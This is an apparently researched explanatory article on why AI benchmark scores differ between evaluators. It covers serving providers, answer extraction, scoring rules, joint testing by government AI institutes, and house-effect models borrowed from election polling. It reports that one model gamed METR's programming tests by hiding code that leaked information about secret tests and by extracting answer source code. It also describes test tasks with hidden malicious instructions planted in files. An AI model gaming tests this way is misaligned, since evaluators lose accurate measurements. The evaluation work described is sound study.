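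Time limits work the same way, though Epoch AI found that only a few responses on GPQA Diamond reached its default ten-minute limit.

### The API and the provider

Many companies offer several ways to send requests to the same model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API over the older Chat Completions format, which many evaluators use because most providers accept it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between interfaces on tau-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers. Both figures come from the developers themselves and favour the interface each recommends.

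An evaluator testing an openly downloadable model also chooses which company runs it. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else constant. Scores differed between providers for every model. Problems with providers were noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than for the established Qwen3.

The causes were mostly mundane. Several providers refused some requests for GLM-4.6 because they had received too many. Others returned empty or truncated answers, in some cases because the real output limit was lower than the advertised one. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. That fault could raise the apparent score at low effort or lower it at high effort, but the other faults all lower scores.

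In its experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. For its regular published results, it keeps retrying until the errors are gone, except in pathological cases. The experiment therefore overstates the spread between careful evaluators, at least the part due to failed requests. An answer cut short without an error message is harder to catch because it looks like a failure by the model.

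Evaluators with secret test questions may not want to send them to the developer's own service, which might otherwise be the natural reference. They then have to run the model on another company's service and try to match known scores. This takes time, and outside evaluators are under pressure to publish soon after a release, when faults in serving a model are most common.

### Reading the answer

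A scoring program usually has to find the answer in a model's output before marking it. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the correct answer exactly, and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored outputs, so the difference comes entirely from the rule. Strict rules lower scores by rejecting correct answers that come with an explanation. Loose rules can raise scores, for instance by treating a letter that appears in the output for another reason as the answer.

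Differences this large are rare. The extraction rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change among those eight was 1.3 points.

An evaluator can avoid extracting answers by reading the probability that the model gives to each option, much as Miller suggested, but this can also change the score. On RedSage-Bench, it raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%, probably because Qwen3.6 couldn't reason before answering.

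### What counts as a success

After the program finds an answer, the score still depends on the rule for what counts as correct. Two of the cybersecurity benchmarks test whether a model can identify the hacking group behind an attack. One leniently accepts other names for the group, such as Fancy Bear for APT28, and even related groups, while the other applies a strict rule. The resulting scores differed by up to 70 points.

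A human might reject code that passes a programming benchmark's hidden tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed code that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected much of it. The tests thus give a higher score than the maintainers would, although the three projects account for only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

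The choice of rule can matter as much as a change of evaluator, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated on METR's programming tasks. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability under three rules:

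| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, even though the model, tasks and attempts are the same. The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. The first interval ends at 40 hours, but leaving the attempts out gives an estimate of 71 hours.

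Each rule for scoring cheating attempts depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting an attempt as a failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved the task properly, and counting it as a success makes the score too high if it couldn't. Excluding these attempts can also bias the score, because the model cheated on some of the longest tasks and METR was left with no data for several of them. METR considers none of the three scores a robust measurement.

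METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators that both count cheating as failure could still get different scores if their prompts or task wording differ.

### Statistical analysis

The last step turns verdicts into a percentage, and evaluators can disagree about what to divide by. In one task in the cybersecurity audit, models must identify the type of weakness behind each of 1,000 software vulnerabilities. Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the program could read, and both were right. The benchmark leaves out unreadable answers, so the model's score is 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task with their own standardised pipeline, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

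Berriche and colleagues' pipeline uses the same conventions across benchmarks as far as the tasks permit. It moved nine of the ten models at least three places from their original rankings on at least one benchmark. On the computer security questions of the older test MMLU, the original and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47. When the researchers resampled the questions, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of samples. This check accounts for the choice of questions but not for the random error of a new run.

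The new ranking may not be correct, because it relies on a language model to find and judge the answers, and some of its conventions are open to dispute. But the audit shows that many pipeline faults affect some models and not others. GPT-5.4 never moved by more than one place, whereas Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on every benchmark. Such faults are evaluator-with-model terms, so they can change rankings, which a house effect cannot do.

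An outsider would also have trouble tracing the same faults. Berriche and colleagues recorded nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks and could not reconstruct 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

### Where developers and outside testers agree

On GPQA Diamond, different evaluators often get nearly the same result. Epoch AI compared its own scores with published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers:

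| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, the comparison could not have detected a small exaggeration, because scores had to differ by about 4 to 6 points to be significant. The standard errors appear to overstate the uncertainty by including variation from the choice of questions, even though both evaluators used the same 198 questions. But Epoch AI also understates the uncertainty by treating the published scores as exact, although a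 developer who ran the benchmark only once could easily be off by two points.

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that came from developers, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each developer's score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers report slightly higher scores, which could reflect better elicitation as easily as exaggeration.

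The comparison rules out anything like the 19-point gap for o1, at least for these models. The contrast makes sense because GPQA Diamond leaves the evaluator far fewer choices than an agent test does. But outside results are scarcest for agent tests. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source of a score for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

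## What government institutes found when they tested the same models together

Published scores seldom come with enough detail to explain why they differ. Government institutes are better placed to find out because they have tested the same models together and read each other's code. Their network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues looked for a later one and had found none by October 2026.

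The institutes cared more about learning how to test together than about the scores. They mostly used openly downloadable models and public benchmarks.

### A gap that came from a fault

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise. The institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US even used the same eight examples. GSM8K was probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but that did not matter for checking whether three institutes would get the same score. At first they did not:

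| Institute | First score (%) | After debugging (%) | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | none given |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | ±0.6 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | ±0.5 |
| Average of the three | 93.7 | 95.8 | |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the initial gap between the Singapore and US scores was about 86 problems, far too many to be due to chance. But no one could tell from the scores alone which institute had made a mistake, or what the mistake was.

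To find out why their scores differed, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After correction, Singapore's score rose 6.3 points, to within 0.2 points of the US score.

When one institute marks a problem as solved and another marks it as failed, logs help explain why by showing what happened on that problem. If both transcripts reach the same number, the fault is in extracting or marking the answer. If one transcript stops in the middle of a calculation, the token limit is the likely cause. If both are complete but reach different numbers, the cause must be something earlier, such as the prompt, the model version or chance. The institutes can then change only the suspected setting and see whether the difference disappears.

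Averaging the first three scores would have given 93.7%, 2.1 points below the corrected average. Nobody would have learned that Singapore's pipeline was losing 6.3 points, and Singapore might have used it again. With ten institutes, the same fault would have lowered the average by only 0.6 points.

The fault also distorted how the other institutes' scores compared with the average. The UK had changed nothing, but its score went from 1.1 points above the average to 1.0 below it when the average was corrected.

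The final agreement is weaker evidence than three matching scores would have been at the start. Singapore corrected its pipeline after seeing the other results, so its second score is not an independent measurement. The institutes also began looking for an error because one score stood out. If all three had cut the model's answers short in the same way, they would have had no disagreement to investigate.

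Singapore AISI calls the corrected results aligned, but the UK and US results still differ by 1.6 points. The two institutes' margins match the standard errors expected for 1,319 problems, so the gap is about twice its standard error. That error is probably even smaller because both institutes used the same problems. The UK used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

### A gap without a wrong score

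The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the test also checks whether a model invents one. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of what the model gives is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). This time the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
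|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | yes | prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US institutes' scores differ by 9.4 points, more than any gap on GSM8K. Debugging would not close this gap, because each institute had tested the model as it intended.

The average score, 77.8%, does not correspond to any setup the institutes chose. The US score is the best estimate of the model's best performance, which the average understates by at least 4.9 points, but it overstates what people get from a simple prompt. The institutes reported how performance varied with the prompting strategy, which is more useful than the average for estimating either.

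The comparison doesn't show which part of the US prompt helped. The US added step-by-step reasoning and more detailed instructions together, and also spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark. Singapore's 4.2-point lead over the UK may come from its four worked examples, but their setups could have differed in other ways.

Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the US gave the examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage, and no second institute tested whether it did.

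### Ten languages and one automatic grader

The second exercise was mainly about languages, and it produced fewer independent measurements than the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, using prompts that tried to get the models to help with crimes, violate privacy or copyright, or ignore earlier instructions. These prompts test safeguards more than capabilities, but they raise the same question of who decides what counts as a success.

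Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings on slightly different systems. A third language model graded the replies, then institutes with speakers of each language checked the grades.

The grader and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The most common cause was a reply that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The grader often accepted such replies.

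The French annotators agreed with the grader on whether a reply was acceptable in 97% of cases, but disagreed more often on whether it counted as a refusal. The 8.3% for French must therefore include more than disagreements about acceptability, so these percentages are not simply errors in the safety score.

Japan's results show how the grader's mistakes affected the scores. On one set of 400 prompts, humans judged 81 of the first model's replies unacceptable. The grader rejected 41 of these and none of the replies that the humans accepted, so it gave the model an acceptability rate of 89.8%, against 79.8% from the humans. For the second model, the grader's rate was 97.3% and the humans' was 92.5%. All the errors were in the models' favour, but they helped the weaker model more, reducing the gap between the two from 12.8 points to 7.5.

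The human verdicts are an imperfect standard. Annotators could see which model wrote each reply and what the grader had decided, which may have made them agree with the grader more often than they otherwise would have. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they reread a reply. Only one person annotated the Telugu replies.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran all the tests. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task in two benchmarks, Cybench and one developed by France. Other members then studied the logs.

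Because of the trouble in the pilot, the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used the UK's Inspect software package, which saved time when they interpreted the results. But if they had standardised their pipelines this way before the pilot, they might all have had Singapore's fault, and no conflicting score would have revealed it.

### Agents and the people who judged them

The network presented the third exercise in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise focused on agents and had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. The US did not participate.

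Singapore led the first part and ran the main tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file the agent had to read. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, and France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark. France and Korea also ran their own variations, while Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations of the English results.

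The two agents, anonymised as Models A and B, behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Two other models, C and D, graded them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that these graders disagreed with humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average. The rates varied by language, from 15 to 36% for Model C and from 23 to 41% for Model D, and were generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

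Humans and graders sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious. When a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, humans recognised it as malicious, but the graders classified it as benign. They also disagreed when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some graders counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

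The French team noticed that the grading prompt required graders to judge whether each task was malicious, even though the test designers already knew. The team wrote an alternative prompt without this step, which removes one source of error.

The graders were usually too lenient, but they were stricter than humans in Mandarin. In Farsi, Model D's errors were mostly too lenient on fraud tasks and too strict on leaks. Applying the same correction to all of Model D's scores would therefore make some of them less accurate.

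Disagreement was more common than in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues think the increase is likely to hold more generally, though they warn that the exercises used different models and tasks. The organisers also now kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the humans, so some of the increase may be disagreement that the earlier procedure had hidden.

The institutes sometimes got different figures even when they analysed the same runs. Canada's analysis gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's gives 60%, possibly because France left out tasks that annotators had marked as impossible to assess.

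### Changing one setting at a time

The cybersecurity part was closer to a controlled experiment. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly released models, anonymised as E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file.

The baseline was ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. The tests of new prompts used a temperature of 1.0 and a separate baseline at that temperature.

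Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, with no significant improvement between five attempts and ten. Clustering by task can produce this pattern. For 79 tasks, a success rate of 60% and a within-task variance of 0.1, the formula for clustered runs gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.5 with five and 4.4 with ten.

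But five attempts are not always enough. When two evaluators compare their scores on the same tasks, only the within-item variance matters, and going from five attempts to ten reduces each score's standard error from 1.6 points to 1.1. The within-item variance was probably substantial here, since Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F did so for 45.

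Model E's success rate fell at higher sampling temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed. Model E's average score on Intercode showed a relative drop of about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F had additional settings that excluded unlikely tokens before each random pick, which may have protected it.

The published accounts disagree about which model was sensitive. The detailed analyses by Seah and colleagues identify Model E, but their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F. The detailed analyses include the measurements and a plausible cause, so the labels were probably swapped in the list and the summary.

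If one evaluator tested the models at a temperature of 0.7 and another at 1.15, they could agree about Model F and disagree about Model E without either making a mistake.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but the transcripts show that it often repeated a plan that had already failed, so reaching the limit doesn't necessarily mean that it needed more tokens. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, by contrast, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a limit that is sufficient for one model can be far too low for another.

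Changing the prompt had no significant effect in a hierarchical statistical model that estimated the effects of all the settings together. But on Intercode, one new prompt lowered Model E's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0%. If about half the tasks have mixed results, the standard error of that difference is at most about 1.8 points for these exact tasks, so the drop is hard to explain by chance. It may not carry over to other tasks or to Model F.

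Removing a tool also had little effect on scores, mainly because the agents found other ways to do the same thing. When they lost the tool for running Python programs, they ran the programs from the command line. But this took much more work, and Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode.

A keyword search found signs of technical faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed one task all ten times. The analysts found that an agent could not download a file it needed for that task, although the file opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

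The keyword search can't show that every such fault caused a failure, and a better agent might have found another way to solve the task. Still, such faults make scores too low for everyone who uses the same test environment, so comparing institutes' scores would not reveal them. The analysts found the faults by reading transcripts and checking whether the tasks worked.

### How much of this was replication

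Adan and colleagues recorded what each of ten institutes did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three. Australia ran models in two, and the US, Japan, France, Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, although both translated prompts and analysed results. The records may be incomplete, especially for the pilot, whose report names only the three leading institutes.

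| Exercise | Who ran the models | Closest thing to a second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | All three institutes' scores on GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia; UK for cybersecurity | Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings |
| July 2025 | Singapore, France, Korea; UK, Australia and EU AI Office for cybersecurity | Tests with some settings changed |

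The GSM8K test is the clearest replication, because three institutes used their own setups to measure the same thing. Japan's and Australia's tests in the second exercise were closer to reproductions. In most of the third exercise, the participants each did part of one large project, so each institute's work added something new but seldom checked another's result.

That division made sense for a network that wanted to cover nine languages and many settings, and using the same prompts and software made the work faster. But this arrangement gave the institutes fewer ways to find each other's mistakes. An institute that only annotates transcripts can find a bad verdict or a broken task, but it can't tell whether the model would have scored higher in a different setup.

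The small number of models limits what can be learned about the institutes from the scores. The pilot tested only Llama, so it could not show whether the UK's lower score on SQuAD 2.0 was typical of its methods or specific to that model. The third exercise labelled its models anonymously, so outsiders also cannot compare its results with other tests of the same models.

The case for using logs to trace the causes of disagreements therefore rests mainly on one benchmark and one model. This example is strong because the gap almost disappeared once the institutes found the cause. But the institutes were cooperating government bodies testing an openly downloadable model on public questions. Evaluators who use secret questions or have confidential access to a model may not be free to share their logs.

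## Estimating each evaluator's house effect, as is done for pollsters

An evaluator's house effect is how much its scores typically differ from those of other evaluators. Evaluators can estimate these effects if they all test the same several models. The institutes' pilot tested only one model, so it could not reveal any institute's house effect. Analysts of opinion polls have estimated house effects for at least twenty years, and the "house" is a polling company.

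### Why polls of the same voters differ

The people who answer a pollster's questions are rarely a fair sample of the electorate, so pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. They also need a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents will vote. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, lists other causes of house effects, including question wording and order and whether people answer by telephone, face to face or online. Companies tend to keep the same procedures from one poll to the next, so the errors recur.

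A newspaper experiment shows how much weighting and likely-voter models can matter. In September 2016, The Upshot (2016), a section of the *New York Times*, polled 867 likely voters in Florida with Siena College and gave the raw data to four other teams. Nobody interviewed anyone new, yet the estimates of Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump ranged from +4 to −1:

| Team | Clinton's lead (points) |
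|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | +4 |
| Franklin | +3 |
| Ruffini | +1 |
| The Upshot and Siena College | +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | −1 |

The team with the highest estimate excluded only the 7% of respondents who said they were unlikely to vote. Teams that used voting records to decide who was likely to vote generally got results more favorable to Trump.

Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, attributes his team's low figure mainly to adjusting for party registration, since the sample contained too many registered Democrats. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the other teams also weighted by party registration, according to The Upshot, and their estimates were +1 and +4.

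The Upshot concluded that the usual margin of error "doesn't even come close" to capturing the total error. Gelman thought the spread was smaller than it looked, because a range of five points corresponds to a standard deviation of about two. Gelman has the better case for this experiment, because interviewing a different 867 people would typically have moved the lead by about 3 points, and adding the differences between the teams raises that to only about 3.6. But all five teams used the same interviews, so any error from the questions or from who answered the phone affected all of them.

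Trump carried Florida in November, as only one team had estimated, but this doesn't prove that its method was the best. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023), from the American association of pollsters, found that about 13% of Florida's voters chose a candidate in the final week, and that this group favoured Trump by 17 points. These late decisions alone could have moved the result by two points after the September poll.

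### Using an election to measure the bias

Jackman applied a statistical model to the 2004 Australian election. Five polling organisations had published 66 polls, with more than 72,000 interviews. Their estimates of support for the Coalition, the governing conservative alliance, ranged from 42% to 54%, a wider range than its results in 22 elections since 1949. Differences between organisations accounted for 41% of the variation.

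In the model, $\alpha_t$ is the Coalition's true support on day $t$, and $\delta_j$ is the bias of organisation $j$. Poll $i$, which organisation $j_i$ took on day $t_i$, gives the result $y_i$:

$$y_i \sim N(\alpha_{t_i} + \delta_{j_i},\ \sigma_i^2) \qquad\qquad \alpha_t \sim N(\alpha_{t-1},\ \omega^2)$$

The first formula treats each poll result as the sum of true support, the polling organisation's bias and random error, whose size $\sigma_i$ depends on the number of respondents. The second treats each day's support as the previous day's support plus a small random change of typical size $\omega$, so polls from one day help estimate support on other days.

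These two formulas alone cannot determine the biases. If true support were three points higher on every day and every bias three points lower, the model would predict exactly the same polls. Jackman therefore fixed support on election day at the 52.74% that the Coalition received.

The middle column below gives his estimates. The last column subtracts their average, −2.9, to show what an analyst would see without the election result. (Jackman, working from unrounded figures, puts the average at −2.8.)

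| Organisation | Bias against the election result | Distance from the five organisations' average |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 | −2.8 |

Galaxy was almost exactly right, and Newspoll underestimated the Coalition by nearly three points. Yet when the five pollsters are judged against the average, Newspoll looks unbiased and Galaxy looks the most biased. Before the election, Jackman had assumed that the polls were right on average, which turned out to be false.

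The online poll and Morgan's mostly face-to-face polls had larger biases than the other three organisations' telephone polls. Jackman warns against blaming the internet itself for the online poll's bias, because the online respondents had also selected themselves.

His model treats each organisation's bias as constant throughout the campaign, and he asked all five to confirm that they had not changed their procedures. When a pollster changes its methods, its bias can change too. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets one company's house effect change from the date it began to include an online sample. AI evaluators also revise their methods, so Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores from before and after its February 2026 revision, for example, would need separate house effects.

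### The error that remains after averaging

Many elections are needed to find out how large polling biases usually are, because a single election can reveal only the bias of the polls that preceded it. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error imply.

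| Election | Typical error of a poll (points) | Expected from sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of the bias shared by an election's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

The last column shows the error that averaging polls does not remove. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that this error arises because pollsters miss the same kinds of people and use similar rules to predict who will vote. According to AAPOR, many polls in 2016 failed to correct for having too many college graduates, who were more likely to support Clinton.

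Across all 608 elections, the errors centred on zero, so the shared bias favoured Republicans in some elections and Democrats in others. Jackman proposed using his 2004 estimates to calibrate polls in the following campaign. That might correct for differences between companies, if they keep their methods, but the bias they share could have changed by then.

The model in this study has no separate term for each polling company, so it treats house effects as extra variation between polls. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) adds house effects to this model and finds that the polls' shared bias was higher in 2016 than in earlier presidential elections, partly because so many voters were undecided.

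The choice of time period could affect such estimates. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) describes typical models of polling error as extremely sensitive to the time between poll and election. For the American state polls, though, the average error was about the same one week before the election as one month before, so voters changing their minds late probably explains little of the error.

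### Three evaluators and four models

The same arithmetic works for AI evaluators. Suppose evaluators A, B and C have each tested the same four models on the same benchmark, with these invented scores:

| Model | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 76 | 64 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| 4 | 72 | 90 | 66 | 76 |

To estimate an evaluator's house effect, take its distance from the average for each model, and then average those distances:

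$$\hat{H}_e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Y_{em} - \bar{Y}_m\right)$$

Here $Y_{em}$ is evaluator $e$'s score for model $m$, $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average of all evaluators' scores for that model, and $M$ is the number of models. From models 1 to 3, the house effects are 0 for A, +6 for B and −6 for C.

These figures predict B's score on model 4. A's score of 72 needs no correction. C usually scores 6 points low, so its 66 becomes 72. B usually scores 6 points high, so it should report about 78, but it reports 90. The extra 12 points are an evaluator-with-model term, meaning they are specific to B's test of model 4.

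Random error is unlikely to explain the 12-point excess. If each score comes from one run of 200 fixed items with a within-item variance of 0.1, its standard error is 2.2 points. The excess combines all twelve scores, so its standard error is then about 3.2 points, and the excess is nearly four times that.

So B's result needs another explanation. B may have tuned its scaffold for model 4, or it may have tested a different version of the model. If B wrote its own questions, some may have leaked into the model's training data. If B tuned its scaffold, 90 would be the best available estimate of the model's best performance, but leaked questions would make it worthless. The scores don't show which of these happened, but the logs might.

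The scores also don't prove that B's result is the unusual one. A and C might share software that fails on model 4 and lowers both their scores by 12 points. If A and C work separately, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to B, because otherwise A and C would both have had to make the same error independently.

Including model 4 would give house effects of −1, +8 and −7. One odd result from B would change the estimates for all three evaluators, so it is better to look for such results before averaging.

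### Why the scores cannot fix the level

If every score in the table were 10 points higher, B's scores would be 76, 86, 96 and 100, and the averages for the first three models would be 70, 80 and 90. B would still be 6 points above the average each time, A level with it and C 6 points below. The excess on model 4 would still be 12 points.

This holds for any constant $c$, because it enters both the score and the average:

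$$(Y_{em} + c) - (\bar{Y}_m + c) = Y_{em} - \bar{Y}_m$$

The constant can also differ between models. If all three evaluators overestimate model 4 by 20 points and model 1 by none, the 20 points cancel in the same way. In the error model with true capability $T_m$ and shared bias $B_m$, the scores contain information only about the sum $T_m + B_m$.

House effects are measured against the evaluators' average, so B's house effect of +6 means that its scores are 6 points above that average, not necessarily 6 points too high. If the true score for model 1 is 66, then B is right, A is 6 points too low and C is 12 points too low. Calculating these errors requires information about the true score that doesn't come from comparing the evaluators with each other.

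Pollsters get that truth from elections. Every few years, they all learn the right answer to the same question on the same day. AI evaluators have nothing equivalent for a model's general ability. They can use an anchor, a case whose right answer is known independently, but an anchor for one model can correct other models' scores only if the evaluators' shared bias is the same for every model.

A constant number of points is also a crude description when scores approach 100%, since B couldn't score 6 points above a true 97%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a success rate $p$, which have no upper limit. On this scale, an advantage that raises a score from 60% to 66% would raise 95% only to about 96%.

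### Estimates from few results

Suppose a new evaluator has tested one model and scored it 8 points higher than other evaluators did. An analyst could estimate the new evaluator's house effect as 8 points, or assume that all evaluators are alike and set the effect to zero. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It treats house effects as having some typical size across the group of evaluators, and moves each evaluator's estimate toward the group average, moving it further when there is less evidence.

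In a simple case, the estimate is

$$\hat{H}_e^{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + s^2/n} \times d_e$$

where $d_e$ is the evaluator's average distance from the others over $n$ models, $\sigma_H$ is the typical size of house effects, and $s$ is the typical size of everything else that affects one comparison. If $\sigma_H$ is 3 points and $s$ is 4, the new evaluator's 8 points shrink to 2.9. If it had stood 8 points above the others on average over eight models, the estimate would be 6.5.

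The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a framework of this kind for AI testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical models, which estimate the results for each group and the variation between groups together. The models are also Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and gets a range of values for every quantity. AISI's summary of the work, also titled *HiBayES*, explains that evaluators often have little data because solving a single task in some agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars.

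In one worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1,257 answers to coding questions and 6,768 to reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of them concern reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, with wide uncertainty. Applied to evaluators, the same method would stop one with thousands of published results from dominating one with a few hundred.

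The groups in this framework's worked examples are subjects, tasks and AI models. Evaluators could be another group:

$$\ln\frac{p_{em}}{1-p_{em}} = \theta_m + h_e + u_{em}, \qquad h_e \sim N(0, \sigma_h^2), \qquad u_{em} \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

The term $\theta_m$ describes the model, including any bias that all evaluators share. The house effect $h_e$ and the term $u_{em}$, which is specific to one evaluator with one model, are both now in log-odds. To separate $u_{em}$ from random error, the analyst needs the number of runs and items behind each score.

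There is some evidence that such methods help with small datasets. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray, 2026) applied a hierarchical model to tests of resistance to adversarial prompts and reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%. AISI has proposed a related model that jointly estimates scores and the quality of automated graders.

Partial pooling limits the influence of one unusual score, but three evaluators are too few to show how much house effects typically vary. The house effects of A, B and C have a standard deviation of 6 points. Even if those three values were exact and came from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all evaluators would run from about 3 to 38 points. How much the estimates shrink therefore depends largely on the prior.

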